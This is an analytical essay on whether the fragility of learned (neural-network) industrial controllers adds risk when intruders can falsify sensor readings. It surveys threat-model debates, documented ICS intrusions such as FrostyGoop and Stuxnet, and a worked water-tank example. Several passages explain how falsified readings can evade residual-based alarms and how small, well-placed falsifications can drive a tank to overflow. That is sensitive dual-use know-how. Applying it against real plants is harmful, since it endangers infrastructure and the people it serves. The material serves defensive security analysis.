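# Does adversarial-example fragility matter when an attacker can write arbitrary sensor values?

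## Learned controllers, falsified readings and the question in dispute

Refineries, chemical plants and waterworks depend on feedback control. An instrument measures a quantity such as a temperature or a tank level, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to reduce the difference. In most plants, engineers chose and tuned the rule that turns measurements into adjustments. In a few, a computer fitted the rule to data or found it by trial and error in a simulation, and the rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. A small, well-chosen change in a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. People who work on the security of such plants disagree about whether this weakness adds to the danger from an intruder who can falsify the measurements.

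### The feedback loop

In a room heated by a radiator, the air has a true temperature, say 18.2 °C. A thermometer measures it as perhaps 18.0 °C, and the controller receives only this reading. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, here 20 °C, and commands the radiator valve to open to 40%. Hot water flows, the room warms, the next reading is higher, and the cycle repeats. The valve's actuator limits keep it between 0% and 100% open, whatever command it receives.

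Proportional control makes the command a fixed multiple of the error, which is the setpoint minus the reading. With a gain of 20 percentage points per degree, a reading of 18 °C opens the valve to 40%, and any reading of 15 °C or less opens it fully. This rule usually leaves a lasting gap, because a valve that has to stay partly open against the cold needs some error to keep it open. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, work through an example in which the gap is half of the requested change at a gain of 1 and still 17% of it at a gain of 5, while a gain of 8 makes the system unstable. Integral control removes the gap by adding a term that accumulates past errors. With K for the gain, τ for a time constant and e for the error, the combined rule is

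u(t) = K·e(t) + (K/τ)·[e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t)]

If the loop settles at all, it settles at zero error, since otherwise the sum would go on changing and the command with it.

That guarantee applies to the reading, not the true value. A thermometer that always reads one degree low will leave the room at 21 °C while the controller's error is zero. The accumulated sum can also keep growing after the valve is fully open, when it no longer affects the room. As Calerga's *PID Windup* explains, the command may then stay at its limit for a long time and cause overshoot. The method is still widely used. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, 97% of which used PID control. PID combines the proportional and integral terms with a third, derivative term that reacts to the error's rate of change, though many installations leave that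 term out.

### Controllers learned from data

A learned controller replaces the hand-tuned formula with a function whose parameters come from training. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the reinforcement-learning version. At each step, a policy maps the vector of measurements to a command, the plant moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the outcome. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For safety, engineers usually train on a simulator, so the quality of the policy depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the plant. In behaviour cloning, the subject of *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a network instead learns to copy the commands that an expert gave in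 recorded situations. With either method, engineers do not set gains directly, and the slope of the command against a reading can differ from one operating point to the next.

Some people who build learned controllers are wary of letting them run alone. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports from a simulated industrial benchmark that the final policies can often be unstable, and proposes a hybrid that augments PID control instead of replacing it. Bloor and colleagues build a PID layer into the policy, so that the network adjusts the PID gains. Both papers are about reliable performance. Instability does not necessarily make a policy exploitable by an attacker, or vice versa.

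Few industrial uses of learned controllers have been documented so far. The longest record is from ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, which uses a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The learned controller ran the column continuously for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant formally adopted it after nearly a year of further testing (Yokogawa, 2023). According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had spent more than four years in routine production without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, so the record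 comes from the vendor and its customer.

A larger installation is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. When Yokogawa (2025) announced the project that October, the controllers were operating but still under detailed evaluation, and first results showed 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases). By contrast, Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that only recommend settings, which operators decide whether to apply.

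The "kernel" in the name of Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, refers to a family of fitted functions other than neural networks, so findings about neural networks do not automatically apply to these two plants. Both plants also kept their older safeguards. At ENEOS, rule-based limits constrain the learned controller, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch back to conventional control. The manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the existing safety and interlock functions stayed intact there too. The strongest safeguard of this kind is an independent trip, a protective device with its own sensor that stops the process whatever the controller commands. None of Yokogawa's announcements mentions a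 test with deliberately falsified readings.

### Falsified readings and fragility

False data injection means replacing or altering sensor readings before they reach the controller. The attacker may tamper with a sensor, the network that carries its signal, or a computer in between. Write access means which readings the attacker can change and how freely.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on classifiers in which the attacker adds a disturbance that makes the network assign a different class, usually with the requirement that the altered input stay close to the original by some measure of distance. A controller that sets a valve outputs a quantity rather than a class, so the equivalent failure is a command far from the one that the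 unaltered reading would have produced. Fragility here means that small, well-chosen changes in a controller's readings cause large changes in its command.

False data injection and adversarial fragility overlap only in part. An intruder who reports 5 °C in a room at 18 °C is injecting false data, but the valve opens fully because the rule works as its designer intended. The controller is fragile if it opens the valve fully when the intruder reports 18.05 °C instead of 18.00 °C.

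Local sensitivity puts a number on this. For a controller u, a reading y and a neighbourhood of radius ε around it, the local sensitivity is the largest value of

|u(y′) − u(y)| / |y′ − y|

over all other readings y′ within ε of y. It is the largest change in command per unit change in reading near that point. The Lipschitz constant L bounds the same ratio over all possible inputs, near and far. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard definition: L is the smallest number for which

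|u(y′) − u(y)| ≤ L·|y′ − y|

holds for every pair of inputs. With several readings the bars stand for a distance between vectors, and readings in different units need a common scale first. The proportional thermostat has L = 20 points per degree, so a falsification of 0.1 °C moves the valve by at most 2 points. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a learned controller commands 40% at 18.00 °C and 90% at 18.05 °C. Its Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000, and half of the previous falsification moves the valve by 50 points.

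Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, falsifying the controller's observations by at most ε can lower its expected total reward by no more than α·L·ε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The factor α depends on the size of the rewards, how heavily future rewards count, and how sharply rewards and the plant's next state respond to changes. A low L therefore limits the possible loss, but the same paper warns that a policy with a high L may still be robust. L is set by the point where the policy's output changes fastest, which may be a reading that the plant never produces. Engineers can easily compute a product of one number per network layer, but this is only a loose upper bound on L.

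Local sensitivity describes a controller's response at a single moment, so it can understate the effect of a lasting falsification, even for conventional controllers. A proportional-integral controller, for example, adds up errors over time. A constant falsification of 0.1 °C barely moves it at first, but it keeps correcting until the room is 0.1 °C off its setpoint.

### What limits the attacker

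A budget is the limit on how far, or in how many channels, an attacker can falsify readings. Papers use the word for at least three different restrictions.

A size limit caps how far the false reading can be from the correct one. The cap may apply to each reading separately (the L∞ norm) or to the straight-line distance over all readings together (the L2 norm). For the room, a size limit might allow any false reading within 0.2 °C of the correct one. Research on images made such limits standard. Zizzo and colleagues doubt that they matter as much in an industrial network, where the wiring doesn't prevent a forged value from being large.

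A limit on the number of channels (the L0 norm) restricts how many readings the attacker can change, but not by how much. Zizzo and colleagues regard this as the minimum restriction on any network attacker, because encryption protects some fields, altering others would produce a malformed message, and the attacker has compromised a limited number of channels. If the room had three thermometers and the intruder controlled one, he could make it report 5 °C or 50 °C, but the other two would still give correct values.

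An alarm sets a different kind of limit. Many plants, or at least many research testbeds, run a model that predicts the next reading. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. A stateless detector compares each residual separately with a threshold, while a stateful detector accumulates residuals over time, so that small persistent deviations add up. An attack is stealthy if it keeps the detector's statistic below the alarm threshold. How far a stealthy attack can falsify a reading depends on the model's accuracy, the state of the plant and what the attacker has already done, so the limit is not a fixed number of degrees. The falsification can be large if the false values fit the prediction.

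In one example, Zizzo and colleagues used recorded data from a water-treatment testbed in which an attack overfills a tank. Their detector, a neural network that predicted flow and level, caught the overflow. They then gave a simulated attacker complete knowledge of the detector and the tank's behaviour, and let him alter the reported positions of the valve and pumps. The accumulated residuals of both sensors fell below the alarm level. The test showed that the alarm could be evaded, but it did not target a controller, and because it used a recording, no operator could have intervened. They also call the attacker very strong. They found that knowing how the process would evolve was crucial for staying hidden, so what an attacker can do with a given budget also depends on knowledge and timing.

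### The two positions

A controller's reachable commands are those an attacker can make it issue in a given plant state and within the budget. The dispute is whether a fragile learned controller has harmful reachable commands that a conventional one lacks, when both do the same job equally well in normal operation.

Sceptics say adversarial-example fragility does not matter when an attacker can write arbitrary sensor values, adapting a general objection to the study of small perturbations in machine-learning security. Someone who can overwrite the thermometer's reading can report 5 °C, and a plain proportional controller will open the valve fully. A report of 25 °C closes it, and values between 15 and 20 °C produce every position in between. The intruder can already put the valve in any position, so a neural network's odd response to a change of 0.05 °C adds no new command, and finding that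 response takes extra knowledge of the network. On this view, the actuator limits, the physics of the plant and any independent trip bound the damage, and they are the same for every controller. Sceptics would rather spend money on keeping intruders away from the sensors than on smoother networks. They can accept that neural networks are fragile, and even that sensor noise makes this a reliability problem, and still deny that it is a security problem.

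The opposing side disputes the premise that the intruder writes freely. A reading of 5 °C in a room that was at 18 °C a minute ago should set off a working alarm, and it would not match two untouched thermometers on the same wall. An intruder who has to stay unnoticed may be able to shift the reading by only a few tenths of a degree. A shift of 0.1 °C immediately changes the proportional thermostat's valve opening by 2 points, while 0.05 °C changes the imagined learned controller's by 50. Fragility could then let an intruder harm a plant with a learned controller using access too limited to harm a conventionally controlled one. This argument requires that the alarm or the redundant sensors really confine the intruder, that the steep region lies near readings the plant produces in operation, and that the effect lasts, because a room or a reactor responds slowly to a valve that jumps for one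 second. It also has to account for what a patient intruder could do to the conventional controller with the same few tenths of a degree if that controller has an integral term that accumulates them.

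## The objection to small-perturbation threat models

Sceptics first made this argument about image classifiers. By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it, and many presented the work as security research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes small, and found no convincing example. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, had helped define the small-change problem a few years earlier. According to the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors had meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score.

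### Five sets of rules for the attacker

The papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed nearly all followed the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may alter it by no more than a fixed distance ε, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues wanted rules that followed from an attacker's actual situation. They distinguished five "action spaces", or sets of inputs from which an attacker can choose:

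- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from an input that the attacker did not choose, and no human may be able to detect the change.
- A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but the attacker may change it as much as he likes if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, and his viewers will put up with odd cropping.
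- A non-suspicious input can be anything that a human would take for a real input. A person on a building's banned list can wear any disguise that the guards fail to notice.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that carries a certain payload. Spam still has to advertise something, and malware still has to run.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all. A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has nobody to fool except the phone.

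*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes five kinds of limit on how an attacker can choose an input. The first allows only changes that people can't distinguish from the original. Gilmer et al. looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need such changes, and found none that convinced them. They had plausible examples for the other four.

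Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers had motivated their work with an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it, but the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work against every model, in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them. Designers of an industrial plant likewise have to cope with sensors that fail or freeze without an attack.

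The paper also describes an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the proposed defences raised the model's error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. For a controller, the equivalent trade-off would be poorer regulation in normal operation in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, unless one knows the attacker's constraints, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

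Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in a section under his own name. He argued that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find such inputs and reuse them. By that standard, a steep region near a controller's usual operating point would be a weakness, because the plant returns to that point day after day.

### An alarm in place of the observer

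Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or may run longer before anyone detects it. They consider subtlety an advantage rather than a requirement, since an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one.

Going unnoticed matters more in a plant than it does with images, because the damage depends on how long the wrong command lasts. A classifier's mistake is complete as soon as it happens, whereas a building takes hours to go cold after its heating stops. If an alarm brings an operator to the controls within minutes, he can switch to manual and the attack may do little damage. Deniability also gives the intruder time, because operators who blame a drifting sensor will send for a technician while he keeps his access.

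Part of the 2018 objection was that distance between images is a poor proxy for what people notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by most measures of distance but almost invisible to a person. A stateless detector avoids this problem because it raises an alarm whenever a reading differs from the predicted value by more than a threshold. However, the intruder's earlier false values may have moved the prediction.

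An intruder who faces an alarm has to produce what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious inputs, which here are readings that neither trigger the alarm nor make the operators suspicious. Small falsifications are one way to do this, but the readings don't have to be close to the truth. Where there is no alarm and nobody is watching, his input is unconstrained and the stop-sign argument applies in full.

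### Recorded intrusions

In January 2024, intruders cut off heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, partly by making controllers report inaccurate measurements. The fullest account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), written for the security company Dragos with details from Ukraine's security service. From the late evening of 22 January into the next day, the intruders sent commands to a municipal energy company's ENCO controllers, which regulate district heating. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company used, so its staff could no longer see what the system was doing. The controllers reported inaccurate measurements, the system ran incorrectly, and customers lost heating in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days.

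Dragos believes that the intruders used FrostyGoop, malware that reads and writes values on devices using Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Dragos's analysts do not give the false values, so it is unknown how far they were from the true ones. The number of people affected is also unclear. Graham and colleagues write that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings, while The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes the security service as saying that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water.

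In the Lviv attack, false measurements led a control system to do harm, and the case fits the sceptics' account. The intruders removed the monitoring system rather than trying to stay below its thresholds. They may have been in the network since April 2023, and the company had not adequately separated its router and servers from the heating controllers.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's October 2025 alert, *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, describes three smaller incidents. At a water facility, intruders tampered with pressure values, which degraded service to the community. At an oil and gas company, they manipulated an automated tank gauge and set off false alarms. On a farm, they manipulated temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo, which could have become unsafe if nobody had caught it in time. The alert names no device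 models and doesn't specify whether the altered values were readings or setpoints, so some of the three may not be false data injection. According to the alert, hacktivists break into such systems to gain media attention, so a less noticeable attack would serve them less well.

In several cases from 2026, intruders attacked the control systems directly, without altering sensor readings. At an Israeli food producer, someone switched two sets of refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In late July, intruders disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states. In Braham, Minnesota, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and workers took manual control and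 restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers. Officials suspected Iran but did not confirm its involvement.

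A joint warning by US agencies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes attacks that are closer to false readings. The attackers altered controllers' project files and manipulated the data on operators' screens, and in a few cases this disrupted operations and cost money. But false values on a screen can mislead operators without reaching the controller.

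Some saboteurs have worked hard to stay hidden. By the usual account, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, recorded readings during normal operation and replayed them while it interfered with the machines, so that operators saw a healthy plant. The replayed readings could be far from the actual ones, but they were convincing because they had been real when recorded. Producing them required no adversarial example. Help Net Security also describes fast16, a sabotage framework with components from 2005, which corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery or giving the engineers any sign that something was wrong. One of its mechanisms acted only when the simulated density exceeded one that uranium or plutonium reaches when compressed in a weapon.

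Both tools fit the concession about duration, since neither would have been much use once its victims noticed it. But none of the published accounts mentions a learned controller, and there appears to be no public incident in which an attacker used an adversarial example against one.

### What each kind of attacker has to know

These routes to damage differ in what they demand of the intruder beyond access.

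| Route | What the attacker changes | What he has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Passwords or network addresses | How to reach the device |
| Direct command | Valve or pump positions | Which positions do damage |
| Large false reading | One or more readings | Which direction does harm |
| Replayed readings | A whole series of readings | What normal operation looks like |
| Adversarial example | One or more readings, slightly | Which commands do harm, what the alarm tolerates, and how this controller responds near the present readings |

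For a room thermostat, the harmful direction is obvious, since a falsely cold reading overheats the room. In a larger plant, it may take an engineer to find it. Help Net Security argues that most attackers lack this knowledge. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but the intruder at the food plant also had to know which valve positions send liquid refrigerant into a compressor, and that the compressor would not survive it. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, is an example of an attempt that fell short. It can spread by USB stick, but the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only adds a block of text to a file. An error in its targeting check also makes it delete itself before that function runs.

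An attacker who uses adversarial examples still needs this knowledge. With a copy of the network, he can work out which small falsification opens a valve furthest, but he still has to know whether an open valve breaks anything. He may also have to keep recalculating, because the most effective small falsification of a neural network's inputs can change when the plant moves to a new state. A falsely cold reading, by contrast, pushes a conventional thermostat in the same direction all day. The extra work makes the falsification smaller, which is useful only if something rules out a large one.

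Such knowledge may be getting easier to acquire. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that attackers could train a model of an industrial process on data from the plant's historian, the archive of its past readings. It thinks this would make advanced attackers fail less often but do little for unsophisticated ones. CSET also suggests that such a model could generate fake readings that cause a plant to adjust itself in damaging ways. More recently, WaterISAC's *Active Targeting of Siemens S7 PLCs* passed on a warning from US agencies about attackers who use AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. That doesn't clearly favour adversarial examples, though, because whatever helps an attacker understand a plant also helps him choose a damaging valve position or a large false reading.

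### Gradients, and doing without them

Much of the later debate has been about gradients. A model's gradient describes how its output changes as each input changes slightly, and an attacker who has the model can use it to calculate an effective small change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that anyone outside research does this by searching a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

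They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about half of these pages, picked out 100 that might be adversarial examples, and studied how each had confused the detector. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, or changing the style of its name.

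Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain, because an educated guess and a calculated change can look alike. Their sample also contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to get a page confidently classified as harmless. Even so, phishers had every reason to use better methods if they needed them, and the crude ones evidently worked well enough.

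The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that most of the expense is in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not in calculating an adversarial example. A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors also showed that a single measure of an attacker's effort can mislead. The winning team needed only 320 queries to the detectors, but that took two people 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

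The claim about gradients has held up in at least one neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever having used gradients to evade a detection model. It adds that the inputs to these models are highly correlated, which makes them harder to alter independently. Plant readings are also correlated, because the same physics produces them all.

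Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still be able to exploit fragility, because an attacker can find adversarial examples by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This search may even be easier against a controller with one reading than against an image classifier, since the controller can only be misled upwards or downwards. With dozens of readings, there are far more combinations to try. Trial and error is also riskier for the attacker in a plant than on a website. Unless the intruder has a copy of the controller, every trial moves a real valve, and operators may notice.

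Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask instead when a robust model is worth its cost. Let A be the accuracy of a normal model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. If a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary error, and training costs nothing, the robust model breaks even at

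z = A·p

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, it can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points. Most companies, they conclude, should not bother.

They acknowledge that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, their equation rearranges to

z = k·p·A / (1 − p + k·p)

and with k = 100 the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points. A wrecked compressor could easily be worth a hundred slightly wrong valve positions, though attacks on any one plant are also much rarer than 1% of its inputs. The formula takes for granted that the robust model prevents the loss. If the intruder can report 5 °C instead and do the same damage, the owner has paid for robustness and prevented nothing.

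Raff and colleagues make the same point about attackers who know everything about a model. They argue that someone with enough access to alter a hospital scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. But they also find that robust models are most likely to be useful as a second line of defence, after a company's systems have been compromised. An intruder who can falsify a plant's readings has already compromised its systems. Whether robustness then helps depends on what else the intruder can do, which their cost model doesn't cover.

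### Why the lack of incidents is weak evidence

It is tempting to settle the matter by pointing out that nobody has recorded an adversarial attack on a learned controller. But there are very few learned controllers to attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one industrial controller in 10,000 is learned and that intruders choose their targets without regard to this. Among 100 compromised systems, roughly the number of targets that CISA counted in July 2026, the chance that none has a learned controller is

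(1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.99

So even if every intruder who came across a learned controller attacked it with adversarial examples, there would be a 99% chance of seeing no such incident, compared with 100% if no intruder ever did. The absence of such incidents therefore barely favours either hypothesis. If one controller in ten were learned, the first probability would fall to about 1 in 38,000, and seeing no incidents would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view. The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise such an attack and publish it, but a valve that swings too far after an error of 0.05 °C looks a lot like sensor noise or poor tuning.

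The better evidence for the sceptics is that intruders, once inside, changed passwords, opened valves and wrote false values with little concern for subtlety. But this is evidence about intruders who face few obstacles, as most of the recorded ones did. The Lviv company had not properly separated its network, and the Canadian sites and many of the American ones were reachable from the internet. An intruder with such easy access has no use for a small falsification. An intruder who controlled only one or two sensors, in a plant that had closed those routes and had a working alarm, would face a different problem, and apart from Stuxnet these incidents give little evidence of how he would solve it.

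## A tank under unlimited and limited falsification

A single water tank is enough to show when the sceptics are right and when they are not. This one is constructed, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It has a base of 1.5 square metres and overflows at 1.1 m. Water leaves at a constant 0.0015 cubic metres a second and enters at 0.003·u, where u is the valve opening from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The true level h therefore changes at

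dh/dt = (0.003·u − 0.0015) / 1.5 = 0.002·(u − 0.5) metres per second

A half-open valve keeps the level steady. A fully open valve raises it by 1 mm a second, and a shut valve lowers it at the same speed. With y for the reading, a proportional controller holds the level at a setpoint of 0.65 m by the rule

u = 0.5 + 2·(0.65 − y)

and the actuator limits clip the result to between 0 and 1.

### When the intruder can write any reading

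If an intruder reports 0.40 m whatever the true level is, the rule gives u = 1, the valve opens fully, and the tank overflows 450 seconds later. If the intruder reports 0.90 m instead, the valve shuts and the tank is empty after 650 seconds. Readings between these two produce every other valve position.

Any controller that fully opens the valve at some reading the intruder can write gives the same 450 seconds, because the valve can't open any further. A useful controller will nearly always have such a reading, since it has to refill the tank when the level is actually low. A simpler tank in *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (2016) has the same problem. Its controller opens the outlet only when the water is high, so an attacker who changes every level report to "low" lets the water rise to "extremely high".

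*Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (Hau, Castellanos and Zhou, 2019) provides a more realistic comparison, using a model of a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. It simulates two ways of cutting off the plant's water supply. One attacker commanded the inlet valve to close, and the other reported the first tank as full so that the controller closed it. The effects on the plant were the same because that valve depends on no other reading. Starting from the highest normal levels, the shortest time an attacker needed to bring a tank to an unacceptable level ranged from 448 to 839 seconds across the three tanks, so 450 seconds is plausible.

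### The sceptical claim and its conditions

The sceptics' argument can be put exactly. Let Y(x) be the set of readings that the intruder can write when the plant is in state x, and let U be the set of all commands that the actuator can carry out. The reachable commands are

R(x) = { u(y) : y in Y(x) }

If R(x) = U in every state, the intruder can produce any sequence of valve positions, just as if he controlled the valve directly. No other controller, however steep, can have a larger R(x), since every controller's commands lie within U.

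In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) use only the actuator limits to compute an outer bound on the states an attacker can reach. The bound holds whatever feedback law or attack produced the commands, so it covers both hand-tuned and learned controllers. They also propose tightening the actuator limits until dangerous states are out of reach, so that safety no longer depends on a controller that someone might hack. In one of their examples, this cuts one actuator's range by about 3% and the other's by about 28%.

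The tank is a harder case because its level does not settle by itself when the outflow is constant. Capping the valve at 60% open delays the overflow from 450 to 2,250 seconds but does not prevent it. The cap also makes refilling a low tank at the normal outflow take five times as long.

The claim holds only if the intruder can write every relevant channel. If the controller used the middle value of three level readings, for example, an intruder who controlled only one sensor could not move that value outside the range of the other two readings. The claim also requires that no check discards or flags implausible readings.

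The third condition is that no controller memory or rate limit keeps the attacker from using the valve's whole range at once. An integral term's accumulated sum, for example, may hold the valve shut for a while after the false readings begin. Such obstacles often only delay the damage. If the valve can move by only 1% of its travel each second, it takes 50 seconds to open from half to full, and the tank overflows after 475 seconds instead of 450.

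With more than one actuator, "the whole range" has to include every combination of commands. Hau and colleagues also describe a tank with one pump at the inlet and another at the outlet. When the level is low, the inlet pump runs and the outlet pump stops, and the reverse happens when the level is high. An intruder who falsifies the level reading can produce either state, but cannot stop both pumps at once. The same restriction appeared in their plant model. Reporting the first tank as nearly empty stopped the pumps that drain it but also kept water flowing in, so the tank filled up. Commanding the pumps directly did not have this side effect.

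A learned controller in charge of both pumps might respond to some odd reading by stopping both. An intruder who can write any reading could then trigger a command that no reading would produce from the conventional controller. The odd reading could be far from the true level, so this wouldn't be fragility in the narrow sense, but a learned controller could still add risk this way under unlimited falsification. Sceptics who think only of a single valve will miss this.

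### Readings within one centimetre of the true level

Now suppose the false reading has to stay within 0.01 m of the true level. The controller could enforce this by rejecting any reading that differs by more than 0.01 m from that of a second level sensor, which the intruder can't tamper with. An alarm that compares readings with predictions usually allows the false reading to be further from the true level.

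The worst the intruder can do to the proportional controller is to report a level 0.01 m too low all the time. The level then follows

dh/dt = 0.004·(0.66 − h)

It rises by 6 mm in the first 250 seconds, takes nearly ten minutes to rise by 9 mm, and never passes 0.66 m.

The next controller is learned and follows the same rule, except that it wrongly opens the valve fully at readings from 0.700 to 0.705 m. The intruder can again raise the level to 0.66 m, but the highest reading he can write there is 0.67 m, 3 cm below the faulty range, so the level stalls as before.

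The fault would matter if something else, such as a blocked outlet, first raised the level to 0.69 m. The intruder could then report 0.700 m and drive the water up to 0.715 m. He could hold it there, but above 0.715 m he could not write a reading low enough to fall in the faulty region.

A third controller has faulty regions of the same width every 0.02 m, starting at 0.67 m. At any moment the intruder can write readings across a 0.02 m range, so from a level of 0.66 m upward, at least one of those readings always opens the valve fully. The proportional part of the rule brings the water only close to 0.66 m, but a one-millimetre ripple is enough to reach that level. The water then rises to overflow in 440 seconds. The whole attack takes about 17 minutes, and no reading is wrong by more than a centimetre, but the intruder has to know where the faulty regions are.

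### Whether the faults connect

The second and third controllers differ in whether the level can get stuck on the way up. It can't rise past a given height if every reading the intruder can write there produces a command of 0.5 or less. At 0.66 m, the intruder can send the proportional controller readings from 0.65 to 0.67 m, which produce commands from 0.50 down to 0.46, so the water stops rising. This is a simple case of Nagumo's condition, by which a system stays inside a region if its motion never points outward at the boundary. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) explains the condition in general form.

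One such height between 0.65 and 1.1 m is enough to prevent an overflow. The controller with a single fault has many, both below 0.69 m and above 0.715 m. The controller with repeated faults has none, because its faults are 0.015 m apart and neighbouring faults connect if the gap between them is no more than twice the permitted error, which is 0.02 m here.

Sensitivity at a single point doesn't distinguish the two controllers. At 0.700 m the single-fault controller's command jumps from 0.40 to 1, which is about as bad as the jumps in the other one, so a test based on the steepest slope would reject both. Such a test could also pass a bad controller. One that held the valve 52% open at every reading above 0.66 m would have no jump larger than 0.04, but once the level had passed that point, the tank would overflow in about three hours even without an intruder.

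A better comparison is the smallest permitted error at which an overflow becomes possible:

| Controller | Permitted error needed for overflow | Highest level with errors up to 0.01 m, starting from 0.65 m |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Just over 0.45 m | 0.66 m |
| One faulty region | 0.395 m | 0.66 m |
| Faulty regions every 0.02 m | 0.01 m | Overflow |

All three controllers have a threshold, and connected faults lower it by a factor of about 45. The repeated faults decide the outcome only when the permitted error is between 5 mm and 0.5 m. At 5 mm they don't matter, and at 0.5 m they hardly matter because the proportional controller's tank overflows too.

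Conventional controllers other than the tank's also have sharp thresholds. Tiwari, in *Attacking a Feedback Controller*, searched a model of a car's adaptive cruise control for falsified speed readings that would cause a crash. The search found none with errors of up to 2.1 m/s, but errors of up to 2.2 m/s could cause a crash in six seconds. This threshold applied to an attack that began when the controller had just taken over. If the controller first ran for two seconds without interference, the attacker needed errors of more than 2.6 m/s to cause a crash in under six seconds. Small falsifications beforehand helped the attacker little, because the controller absorbed them as it absorbs noise. Tiwari suggests that a monitor that discards readings more than 2.1 m/s off could almost guarantee safety. By the same reasoning, a monitor on the tank could allow errors of up to 45 cm with the proportional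 controller, but less than 1 cm with the repeated faults.

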